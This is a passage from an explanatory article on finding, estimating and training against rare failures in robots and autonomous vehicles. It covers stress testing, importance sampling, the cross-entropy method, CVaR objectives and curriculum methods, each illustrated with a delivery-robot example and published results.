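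With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same vertical instruction, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that it can uncover real design faults as well as freak manoeuvres.

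Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other did not. The search found flights in which only ACAS X failed from 10 of 2,700 starting positions, and flights in which only TCAS failed from 22. A robot builder could compare a policy before and after training in the same way, to look for hazards that training made worse.

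Later testers replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that this approach found more likely failures than tree search did, with less effort. However, Corso and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning methods often need a lot of data and are sometimes brittle to train.

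### Learning from weaker versions

All of these searches work poorly when the robot almost never fails and the only signal is whether it did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, address this by learning from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail much more often. During training they record each run's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the run failed, then train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the first two. Because a prediction takes almost no computation compared with a run, they test the final policy by drawing a batch of starting conditions from p, running only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeating until a run fails.

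The predictor needs to rank scenarios by how likely the final policy is to fail in them, but it doesn't need to get the failure rate right. Suppose the probability of failure is g(θ) × h(version), where g measures how hard the scenario is and h measures how fallible that version of the policy is. The ranking then depends only on g, and a version that fails 1,000 times as often provides 1,000 times as many examples for learning g.

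Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. The starting condition was the track shape for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid. The figures below are the expected numbers of runs needed to find one failure, given as medians over five trained policies with ranges in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
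|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, that cut the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs, but random testing would need more than 300,000 to have a 95% chance of producing a single fall. A builder could easily run as many random tests as training runs, see no falls, and conclude that the policy never falls.

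They also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this usually beat random testing, taking a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. But for one of the five policies, none of the old failures recurred, even though the policy still fell from other poses, so it had learned to handle the cases it had met without becoming safe in general.

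Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the predictor is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Suppose early versions of the delivery robot hit people by taking corners too fast. The final version slows down, but when somebody steps out, it backs away and hits whoever is behind it. A predictor trained on the early crashes will keep selecting fast approaches and sudden step-outs, with nobody behind the robot. This seems more likely the more successfully training removes the old failures. Making some of the runs random limits how much a poor predictor can slow the search. If half are random, the search takes at most about twice as long as random testing alone.

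### The worst, the likeliest and many different failures

These methods don't all look for the same thing. Suppose that the delivery robot's 100 collisions per million runs fall into four groups:

| Failing scenario | Collisions per million runs | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the left, dry floor | 70 | 0.4 m/s |
| Adult walks out from the right, dry floor | 20 | 0.5 m/s |
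| Adult walks out from the left, wet floor | 9 | 0.8 m/s |
| Child runs out from the left, wet floor | 1 | 1.2 m/s |

If the danger score is contact speed, a search for the worst failure returns the child on the wet floor. Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES search for the worst failure by default, because they minimise f without using p. The result can justify a safeguard that works in every case, such as a lid on the cup. But a worst-case search tends to push every parameter to the edge of its range, where scenarios are often implausible or unsolvable. Lee and colleagues point out that a failure is almost always reachable if the environment is hostile enough, since an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

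Adaptive stress testing would return the case where the adult comes from the left on a dry floor. Fixing that case would prevent 70% of the collisions, so it is the natural place to start if the aim is to reduce their number. But the standard reward treats all failures as equally bad, so once the search has found one, it looks only for more likely versions of it, even if others would be more severe. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* changes the reward to count severity as well as likelihood, which seems a sensible compromise when some failures would do much more harm than others.

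A search that returns all four groups is probably the most useful for training, since a policy may learn little beyond the failures it practises on. Ordinary searches are bad at this because they are rewarded for finding the same failure again. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) push reinforcement-learning searches onto other paths by lowering the reward along a run that the search has already mastered. They lower it at the step where the chosen disturbance most outscores the next best. They tested the method in a chase on a 4 × 4 grid, which is little evidence of how well it would work on a robot. Quality-diversity search goes further by keeping the most dangerous scenario of each of many kinds.

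Pedrielli and colleagues consider any failing scenario worth knowing about, however slight the violation. Their Part-X algorithm divides the parameter space into regions, fits a separate Gaussian process to each, and labels each region as failing, safe or undecided. It keeps splitting the undecided regions and testing inside them. It estimates which parts of the space contain failures and how much of its volume they fill, so even a search that finds no failure gives some indication of how likely it is that one remains. Volume is a poor guide to how often failures occur, though. Wet floors might take up half of the parameter space but account for only a tenth of the delivery robot's collisions.

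## Estimating and sampling rare hazards

Most search algorithms find failures without measuring how often they would occur. A builder needs that rate to decide whether the robot is safe enough to work among people. The builder could estimate it by counting collisions in runs drawn from p, but for the delivery robot, getting within 10% takes about a million runs. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by drawing them from a distribution q in which hazards are common, then correcting for the difference between q and p.

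### Weighting each run

The correction is a weight for each run, w(θ) = p(θ)/q(θ). If q produces a scenario 500 times as often as p does, each run of it counts as 1/500 of a run. The estimate of the failure probability P from N runs is

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(θᵢ) × F(θᵢ),

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. To see that this is correct on average, multiply the chance of drawing each scenario by what it adds to the estimate, and sum over all scenarios:

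Σ q(θ) × [p(θ)/q(θ)] × F(θ) = Σ p(θ) × F(θ) = P.

The q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased whichever q the engineer picks, provided that q can produce every failing scenario that p can.

In the running example, a person steps out in 1 run in 1,000, and 1 in 10 of these encounters ends in a collision. If the engineer puts half of all runs in the step-out region, the weight there is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 5% of all runs end in a collision. The estimate averages 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which is the true collision rate. The variance of one run's contribution is 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001², or 19 times the square of the true rate. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 19/0.1² = 1,900 runs.

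This works only if the engineer is right about where the failures are. Outside the region, the weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If one of the 1,900 runs ends in a collision there, it alone adds 2/1,900, or about 0.001, to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. Focusing more tightly on the region makes this worse:

| Share of runs in the step-out region | Weight inside | Weight outside | Runs for 10% error | Added by one failure outside |
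|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (same as p) | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 2 | 1,900 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.00101 | 100 | 910 | 0.11 |

Moving from 50% to 99% only halves the number of runs, but it makes a surprise outside the region a hundred times as disruptive.

The ideal q is p restricted to failures:

q\*(θ) = p(θ) × F(θ) / P.

Every run drawn from q\* fails and has a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the right answer. But to build q\*, the engineer would have to know which scenarios fail and already know P, the quantity the test is supposed to find. Practical methods can therefore only approximate q\*.

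The weights also let the engineer change p without new runs, which helps when p is partly a guess. If the robot moves to a hospital where people step out in 1 run in 100, the engineer can reuse the same 1,900 runs with a weight of 0.02 inside the region, and the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000. The same kind of weight can correct for showing hazards too often in training.

### The cross-entropy method

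The cross-entropy method learns an approximation to q\* from simulated runs. The engineer chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters φ, such as normal distributions with different means. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a few thousand scenarios from the current q, starting with p, and record the margin f(θ) of each run.
2. Find the level γ that separates off the most dangerous runs, typically 1% to 20% of them. If γ is below zero, where actual failures begin, raise it to zero.
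3. Give each run at or below γ its weight p(θ)/q(θ), and ignore the others.
4. Choose the φ that maximises Σ wᵢ × log q_φ(θᵢ) over the remaining runs. This makes the dangerous scenarios as probable as possible under the new q.

Once γ has reached zero and q has settled, the engineer draws a fresh sample from q and computes P̂. The algorithm uses a moving level because the first sample will probably contain no collisions. It starts by fitting q to the closest misses and then works towards real failures.

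If q is a normal distribution over the delay before a person steps out, step 4 sets its mean to a weighted average of the delays in the dangerous runs. Suppose these delays are 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The new mean is 1.35 seconds, compared with a plain average of 1.5. The weights pull q towards the dangerous scenarios that are most common under p. CMA-ES doesn't do this, because it weights scenarios only by how dangerous they are.

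O'Kelly and colleagues tested the method with six simulated cars on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. One was the automated car under test, and the other five were controlled by a neural network trained on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers. The method could vary the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 parameters of that network. A run counted as dangerous if its minimum time to collision fell below a set threshold, and the strictest threshold tested was 0.14 seconds.

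Compared with plain sampling, the learned distribution q produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous scenarios and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. The gains were largest for the rarest events, which occurred in about 1 run in 100,000. In scenarios drawn from q, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. Many of these scenarios were sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes it lower for a sideswipe than for a head-on or rear-end crash.

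These ratios don't count the runs used to learn q. The method used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs to learn q, then another 100,000 runs for the estimate. At the strictest threshold, the standard error was still 45% of the estimate. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about half as large. The method learned q in fewer runs for a second car, which steered by camera images. Using the settings from the first car, it needed 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and the new q produced up to 18 times as many dangerous scenarios as plain sampling. A robot builder who has to find good settings from scratch will probably save few runs on the first test.

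### Splitting and bridge sampling

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose 1 delivery run in 10 brings a person within 10 m of the robot, 1 in 10 of those within 5 m, 1 in 10 of those within 3 m, and 1 in 10 of those ends in a collision. Multiplying the four shares gives a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 runs. The algorithm estimates the first share from ordinary runs. It keeps the runs in which a person came within 10 m, randomly makes small changes to them to produce new runs that also meet this condition, and counts how many bring a person within 5 m. It then repeats this process for 3 m and for collisions.

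With 3,600 independent runs at each level, the relative variance of each share is 0.9/(0.1 × 3,600) = 0.0025. The four variances add up to 0.01, which corresponds to a relative error of 10%. The four levels take 14,400 runs in total, and the engineer doesn't need to know in advance where the collisions are. In practice the runs aren't independent, because each scenario is a slightly altered copy of another. If the changes are too small, thousands of runs may all descend from a few early near-misses. The method also needs a graded danger score to define its levels.

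*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the sharp cut-offs with gradual ones. The method moves from p to the failures through a series of distributions, each penalising safe runs a little more than the last. Bridge sampling estimates the ratio between neighbouring distributions using runs from both, and multiplying the ratios gives P. This works well only where neighbours overlap, so a neural network learns to transform the scenario space to bring them closer together. The algorithm also uses the slope of the danger score to move towards failures, and that slope can be hard to obtain from a simulator with contacts and collisions.

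### Removing the uneventful steps

Importance sampling becomes harder when the hazard is a series of moves rather than a fixed setting, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the simulator's own transition probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the probabilities of the chosen disturbances. Small differences in those probabilities still compound. If q makes each of 200 moves slightly less likely than p does, so that each step has a weight of 1.1, the run has a weight of about 190 million, compared with 1.33 if q alters only three moves by the same factor.

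In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around an automated car to make dangerous moves only at critical moments. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical states from each recorded run and joins the critical ones together, so that the reward for a crash passes back only through the steps that could have affected the crash. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, this removes the long stretches in which drivers and pedestrians behave as expected but keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

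The aim is to remove noise from the gradient, as in Liu and Feng's argument for ignoring normal runs. For the delivery robot, training might skip 17 seconds of empty corridor and keep the 3 seconds after a person comes near the corner.

The team also tested a real car on a track. In a run at Mcity that Michigan Engineering (2023) photographed, a person sat in the driver's seat while a simulation supplied the surrounding traffic. The virtual cars could drive dangerously without putting anyone at risk. The team claims that the method speeds up testing at least a thousandfold. Robot builders could likewise have a real robot avoid simulated passers-by, as long as they can add the simulated people to its sensor data convincingly.

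Later work shows how much the result depends on knowing which moments are critical. Engineers usually identify these moments by running a surrogate, here a simple driver model that stands in for the tested car. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated a car overtaking two others. When they used a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimate never reached the true crash rate. The surrogate stayed safe in some situations where the tested car could crash, so the test hardly ever sampled them.

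Yang and colleagues solved the problem for all three cars they tested by averaging three surrogates, which had normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. This was 27 to 36 times as efficient as plain sampling. They then used dense reinforcement learning to find the mixture of surrogates that best matched each car, which cut the number of tests by a further 22% to 38% and raised efficiency to 43 to 46 times that of plain sampling.

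That is well short of a thousandfold, but the two studies used dense reinforcement learning for different jobs, so the second is not a failed replication of the first. The tuned mixtures still needed 1.5 to 3.7 million tests per car, compared with 70 to 157 million for plain sampling. Conditions were also favourable, because one of the three tested cars was identical to one of the surrogates. A learned robot policy may behave much less like any simple script its builder could use as a surrogate.

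### When the error bar misleads

A surrogate that overlooks some failures causes a more general problem that the usual error bar doesn't show. Suppose that in another 1 run in 10,000 the delivery robot reverses into someone standing still, which makes the true collision rate 2 in 10,000. The engineer doesn't know about this second hazard and still puts half of the 1,900 runs in the step-out region.

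The other 950 runs contain 0.095 of these collisions on average, so about 91% of tests contain none. These tests give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. If one such collision occurs, the estimate rises to about 11 in 10,000. The average over many tests is correct, but hardly any single test comes close to it. The error bar is small in most tests because the engineer computes it from the spread of the runs, and those runs include no collisions from the second hazard.

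*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this. Let X be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the system fails if X is very high or very low. The engineer knows only about the high failures, so q is the same distribution moved up to centre on them. If failures occur at 4 or above and at −3 or below, the true failure rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, but a draw from q falls below −3 less than once in 700 billion runs. Although the method is unbiased, a test of 10,000 runs will almost certainly give a rate of about 3 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low, with an apparent error of 2%.

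The cross-entropy method can make this mistake by itself if the family of distributions is too simple. In one of Arief and colleagues' experiments, the failures fell into two groups. With a single normal distribution, the method found only one group and consistently underestimated the rate by about 50%, even though its apparent relative error was mostly under 5%. With a mixture of two normal distributions, it performed well. Multilevel splitting also underestimated the rate, by 30% to 40%.

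Corso and colleagues found the same problem with a pendulum that a controller tries to balance while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum falls to the left or right in about 1 run in 50,000. With continuously varying pushes and one sampling distribution, the cross-entropy method underestimated the probability of a fall by 52% on average, and a neural network that chose each push underestimated it by 51%. They then trained two such networks side by side, assigning each run to the network more likely to have produced it. The networks specialised in falls to opposite sides, and the average error dropped to 4%. The improvement may not carry over to more complicated robots, since the neural-network methods failed in early trials with many disturbances at each step.

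The results of O'Kelly and colleagues may show signs of the same bias. For the first car, their cross-entropy estimate was lower than the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs at three of four thresholds, once by about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-guided car, it was lower than the plain-sampling estimate at all four. This could be chance, since the thresholds share the same runs, but missing a group of failures would produce the same pattern.

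Defensive sampling, a common safeguard, draws a fixed share of runs from p. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, which limits how much the variance can grow. But it doesn't make an overlooked hazard much easier to find, because the runs drawn from p encounter it only as often as plain sampling would. Corso and colleagues saw no benefit from it in the pendulum test, and suggest this is partly because the runs drawn from p never produced a failure. Starting several searches from different places and building q from everything they find is probably a better use of the runs.

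### Upper bounds in place of estimates

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, estimates an upper bound that P is unlikely to exceed, rather than P itself. This is often enough for a safety decision, because a bound that is too high leads to unnecessary caution, while underestimating P can lead to a robot hurting someone.

The method assumes that danger is monotone, meaning that if one scenario fails, any scenario that is at least as bad in every parameter fails too. The engineer arranges the parameters so that larger values are worse. If a run is safe, all milder scenarios are therefore safe too. For example, if the robot stops in time at 1 m/s on a floor with a friction of 0.4, it will also stop at any lower speed on any floor with better grip. The method treats all remaining scenarios as possible failures. The resulting region contains all the real failures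 and usually some safe scenarios, so its probability is an upper bound on P.

The jagged boundary of this region makes it hard to sample. The method therefore trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then shifts the network's cut-off until everything on the safe side is covered by a safe run. An optimiser finds the most likely scenario in each part of the remaining region, and q becomes a mixture centred on these scenarios. Because the optimiser searches the network's region rather than relying on earlier failures, it can find parts that the first search missed. In the experiment with two groups of failures, the method started from the runs of the flawed cross-entropy search and still produced a valid bound.

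Bounds can be loose, and in a random-walk test they were up to 2.5 times the true probability. In a car-following test, Arief and colleagues say that 1,000 simulated runs, taking about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. Their quoted error of about 1% covers only the sampling error of the bound, not the gap between the bound and the true rate.

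The guarantee depends on the assumption of monotone danger. Arief and colleagues plotted crashes for pairs of parameters in the car-following test, and the plots support the assumption but don't prove it. The assumption is plausible for the robot's speed and the slipperiness of the floor, but false for the timing of a step-out. If the person appears a little later, the robot may be too close to stop, but if they appear later still, it has already gone past. A safe run with a late step-out therefore doesn't show that an earlier one would be safe, and reversing the timing scale doesn't fix this.

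Plain sampling can still bound the rate of a hazard like this. If n independent runs drawn from p contain no failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that the delivery robot collides outside the step-out region in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the engineer needs about 30,000 runs without such a collision. The bound holds whatever the shape of the failure region, but only if p is trustworthy. The engineer also has to repeat the test after retraining, because the new policy may fail where the old one was safe.

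## Training on hazards shown more often than they occur

A builder who oversamples step-outs to measure the collision rate can train the policy on the same runs. The measurement needs the weights p/q, but the builder can choose whether to use them in training. The policy still learns to do well under p if the builder uses the weights, but otherwise it learns to do well under q, where people step out much more often.

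### Training with the weights

Let g(θ) be the gradient that one run of scenario θ produces. For N runs drawn from q, the weighted gradient is

ĝ = (1/N) × Σ [p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ)] × g(θᵢ).

As with the collision rate, the weights make ĝ equal the gradient under p on average. If half of the delivery robot's runs contain a step-out, and those runs have a weight of 0.002 while the rest have a weight of about 2, the collision part of the gradient becomes far less noisy. The steering and spilling part has about twice the variance, because there are half as many ordinary runs and each counts double. This is normally a good trade, since ordinary runs are plentiful.

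Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied rare, important events that happen regardless of what the robot does, such as a person stepping out from behind a corner. They assumed a simulator in which the engineer can raise the probability of such events, and used importance sampling to learn from the altered runs. Their algorithms estimate a policy's expected return from each state. They proved that these algorithms converge, both when storing a separate value for every state and when fitting an approximation.

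This approach requires the engineer to know in advance which rare events matter. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes that requirement by learning q together with the policy. In the paper's example, certain unusual winds can crash a helicopter. After each simulated run, the algorithm updates the policy using the weighted gradient and updates q to reduce that gradient's variance, which should make the dangerous winds more common in training. Crash penalties are also much larger than ordinary rewards, so policy parameters that matter only in a crash need a different step size from the rest, and the algorithm sets each parameter's step size separately. Ciosek and Whiteson report that the method learned better and faster than an ordinary policy gradient on variants of a standard car-on-a-hill task and on a simulated robot arm.

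They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum for any q that gives every outcome some probability. A poor q only slows learning, but it does so severely if it almost never produces a particular hazard. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) chooses q more directly, using Bayesian optimisation at each iteration to find the q that should improve the policy most in a single update.

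### Leaving the weights out

Suppose the delivery robot loses 2 points in every run where it slows down at the corner and 110 points for each collision, and that slowing down prevents all collisions. As before, 1 in 10 step-outs ends in a collision if the robot goes fast.

| Share of runs with a step-out | Average loss from going fast | Loss from slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the real rate) | 0.001 × 0.1 × 110 = 0.011 | 2 | Fast |
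| 18% | 0.18 × 0.1 × 110 ≈ 2 | 2 | About equal |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.1 × 110 = 5.5 | 2 | Slow |

A policy trained on the 50% mix without weights will slow down at the corner. A policy trained on the same runs with weights will take it at full speed, because at the real rate going fast is better unless a collision loses more than 2/0.0001 = 20,000 points, and under this reward it loses only 110. So a builder can find the hazard, show it to the robot thousands of times, correct the gradient properly, and still end up with a robot that doesn't slow down for it.

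Showing step-outs 500 times too often has the same effect on this decision as multiplying the harm by 500, so the unweighted policy behaves as if the penalty for a collision were 55,000 points instead of 110. Whether that is too much depends on what a collision does. If a point stands for one second of delay, 110 points is less than two minutes of the robot's time, which is far too low a penalty for a scald. The 55,000 points come to about 15 hours, which many people would accept, so in this case unweighted training happens to correct a badly chosen reward. If the robot only bumps into a cardboard box, 110 points may be about right, and slowing down is then overcautious because it loses 2 points per run to save 0.011.

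Training this way makes the robot cautious by an amount nobody chose. Raising the share of step-outs from 15% to 20% flips the robot's behaviour, yet an engineer might make that change just to speed up learning. The multiplier also differs between hazards. Of the four groups of collisions in the search example, the most common happened 70 times per million runs and the rarest once. If the builder trains on all four equally often, the rarest gets a multiplier 70 times as large as the most common, regardless of how severe the injuries are in each group.

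It seems better to first set the reward's collision penalty to the size it should be, and then oversample hazards with weights. Raising the penalty does not replace oversampling. A penalty of 55,000 in 1 run in 10,000 has the same average as a penalty of 110 in 1 run in 20, but over 500 times the variance, so the policy would learn from it very slowly.

The weights require a reliable estimate of p, which may not exist for an indoor robot. Liu and Feng warn that a car that overestimates how often other road users behave dangerously will drive too conservatively, while one that underestimates it will fail unexpectedly. If the builder thinks step-outs could be ten times as common as the best guess, some deliberate overweighting is a reasonable safety margin, provided the builder records the number used.

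### Hidden and visible hazards

None of this matters if the robot can tell which scenario it is in. If a mirror at the corner always shows whether someone is coming, the policy can slow down when it sees a person and go fast when it doesn't. Having people step out in half of the training runs then gives it more practice at handling them, without changing what it should do when the mirror shows no one.

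Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, make this precise. The best action depends on the probability of each scenario given what the policy has observed so far, h:

p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) × P(h | θ).

If the observations fully determine θ, replacing p with q makes no difference, provided that q includes every scenario that p does. If they leave some doubt, the base rate still matters. Suppose the robot hears footsteps before 90% of step-outs and in 5% of other runs. The chance of a step-out after footsteps is then 1.8% at the real rate, but 95% in the half-and-half training mix. A policy trained on that mix without weights will overreact to footsteps, at least if the collision penalty was right to begin with. Footsteps are still a useful clue, because at the real rate, slowing down only after hearing them is worthwhile once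 the collision penalty exceeds about 1,130 points, compared with 20,000 for slowing down at every corner.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot. A curriculum that concentrates on ice could produce a car that drives very slowly in fair weather. One remedy is to draw the hidden parameters from p and let the curriculum control only the rest. The car will then drive sensibly on average, but it will get little practice on ice.

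Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the practice and corrects the odds:

1. The curriculum picks a scenario, which may be full of ice, and the policy chooses an action from what it observes there.
2. A second simulator copies the current physical state and redraws the hidden parameters from p, given everything the policy has observed so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the action, and training uses the reward and next state that result.
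4. The original run continues, so the policy keeps meeting the situations that the curriculum chose.

For the delivery robot, the second simulator would put a person behind the corner in only 1 run in 1,000 while the robot approaches, so the robot learns an approach speed that reflects the real risk. Once a person is in view, the redraw keeps them there, so the robot still gets plenty of practice at braking and swerving. Weighting whole runs doesn't preserve that practice, because the weight of 0.002 reduces how much the robot learns about braking as well as about approach speed.

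Jiang and colleagues tested this in a racing game with black ice that the policy couldn't see. Under p, about 6% of the track was icy on average. They trained ten policies with each method and measured their returns on tracks with different amounts of ice:

| Icy share of the track | Scenarios drawn from p | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice drawn from p | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
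| As under p | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did no worse under normal conditions and clearly better on very icy tracks. This is decent evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't show that a curriculum can cause over-caution, because the uncorrected curriculum included less ice than random sampling did. That curriculum chose scenarios by estimated regret, which was higher on ice-free tracks because they offered higher returns. Its policies probably did badly because they had too little practice on ice.

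A simpler experiment did show the effect of a distorted base rate. The policy had to cross up to eight rooms and then eat an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time but earned only 3 points, while the banana earned 10, so always choosing the banana was best, averaging 3 points against 2.1 for the apple. The uncorrected curriculum kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and its policies performed worst. Policies performed best when the apple was correct a fixed 70% of the time and the curriculum still selected the rooms.

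SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any state, which is a common feature, and knowledge of p for the hidden parameters. In the racing game, the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first and redrew the ice from the exact probabilities. A builder who has to guess how often people step out can't draw from exact probabilities.

### Optimising the worst outcomes

Instead of changing how often hazards appear, a builder can change the objective so that bad outcomes count for more. The usual choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Let R be the return of a run and v the α-quantile of R, the level below which the worst share α of runs fall. Then

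CVaR_α = the average of R over runs with R ≤ v.

With α = 5%, the policy maximises its average return over the worst 5% of runs. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Suppose an uneventful fast run returns 10 points, a collision −100, and a slow run 8.

| α | CVaR of going fast | CVaR of slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.99 | 8 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 8 |
| 0.2% | 4.5 | 8 |

At α = 0.2%, the tail is the worst 1 run in 500, and collisions make up 5% of it. The loss from going fast is 5.5 points, the same as when half of the training runs contained a step-out. As long as collisions are rarer than α, CVaR multiplies the harm by 1/α. The policy slows down only when α is below about 0.55%. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often set α between 1% and 5%. At those levels, this robot would still take the corner at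 full speed, so a builder who picks a conventional α can't assume that the policy will be cautious about hazards much rarer than α.

Optimizing CVaR also makes poor use of data. The standard method collects a batch of runs, ranks them by return, and trains only on the worst fraction α. With α = 1%, a batch of 400 runs provides only four to train on.

The discarded runs may be the most useful for training the policy. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate this with a maze in which a short path passes a guard post. In 20% of runs, a guard is there and deducts 32 points on average. The short path gives the best average return, but the long path gives the best CVaR at α = 5%. When trained with the standard method, the agent took the long path in as many as half of the runs in a batch. None of these runs were used to update the policy, because their returns were too high to be among the worst 5%.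 In most updates, the worst runs were ones in which the agent wandered without reaching either the goal or the guard. These runs all scored −32, so the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if the worst quarter of returns are all equal, α is 5% and each batch has 400 runs, the chance of escaping it within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

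A run can go badly because the conditions were bad or because the policy acted badly. The CeSoR algorithm concentrates on bad conditions but still learns from good actions. It uses the cross-entropy method to oversample conditions that lead to low returns, and draws 20% of each batch from p to detect changes in which conditions are dangerous. It also lowers α gradually from 100%, reaching the target after 80% of training, so early on the policy learns from nearly all of its runs, including the successful ones. Both parts were necessary in the maze. Without oversampling, the policy took the short path, and without the gradual change in α, training failed in the same way as the standard method.

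In a driving game with α = 1%, the policy had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds. That car chose a new action 20 times per run and braked hard with a probability of 0.2% each time, so about 4% of runs contained an emergency stop. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a larger gap, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare crashes that the policy trained on average return had. In another test, the policy had to rent enough servers for occasional surges in demand. The standard CVaR method was too cautious and kept eight running all the time, while CeSoR kept five and added more when it needed them.

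CeSoR keeps the weights p/q in its gradient, so in principle its objective is the CVaR under p. But in the experiments, Greenberg and colleagues limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. In the delivery robot's half-and-half mix, a step-out should have a weight of 0.002. The limit would raise it to 0.2, so the hazard would count 100 times as much as it should, on top of the emphasis CVaR already gives it. A builder who oversamples very rare hazards should check how many weights hit the limit.

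*Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of sampler but does not change the objective to CVaR. Its algorithm, RACGEN, runs two curricula at once. The main curriculum starts with easy conditions and moves towards p. The auxiliary curriculum looks for conditions with low returns under the main one and shows them more often. RACGEN uses weights to fit the auxiliary sampler but not to update the policy. By Jiang and colleagues' argument, leaving the policy updates unweighted should do little harm here, because the policy observes the conditions directly.

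In a simulated moon landing with varying gravity and wind, RACGEN gave higher returns than most competing methods and did best in difficult conditions. It did slightly worse than some of them in easy conditions, and Koprulu and colleagues suggest that it trained too little on those. Oversampling without the main curriculum did nearly as well in this task, but in a task about steering through a doorway, it stopped improving early.

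These tests used Cauchy distributions, which put about a fifth of all draws more than three scale units from the centre. Although each extreme condition was rare, extreme conditions as a group were fairly common, unlike a collision that happens once in 10,000 runs. The experiments also measured returns and task success, so they provide little evidence about dangerous failures.

### Predictive Safety Curricula

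In September 2026, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at the Swiss robot maker ANYbotics published *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, a test of unweighted oversampling on real robots. They trained four-legged robots to walk over rough ground and climb stairs. The main danger they measured on hardware was to the robot, from knocking its shanks (lower legs) against steps.

They first defined a safety cost. At every step of a simulated run, the robot incurs a cost if its body tilts too far, if its legs fold up too close to its body, or if a thigh or shank touches something. They then trained a second neural network, called a critic, to predict the total future cost from the robot's current state, with later costs counting for less. The critic predicts 32 quantiles of this total, ranging from the cost if things go well to the cost if they go badly.

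The priority of a state is the average of its two highest quantiles. This is a CVaR covering roughly the worst 6% of outcomes, with high values bad this time because they are costs. The algorithm averages this number over a run, and then over recent runs with the same terrain, difficulty and walking command. To choose the next training conditions, it combines three scores:

priority = 0.7 × predicted risk + 0.2 × time since last use + 0.1 × lack of past runs.

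It draws 30% of its samples uniformly so that no setting disappears. It also stores random events from risky runs, such as a particular friction value or a push, and reuses them.

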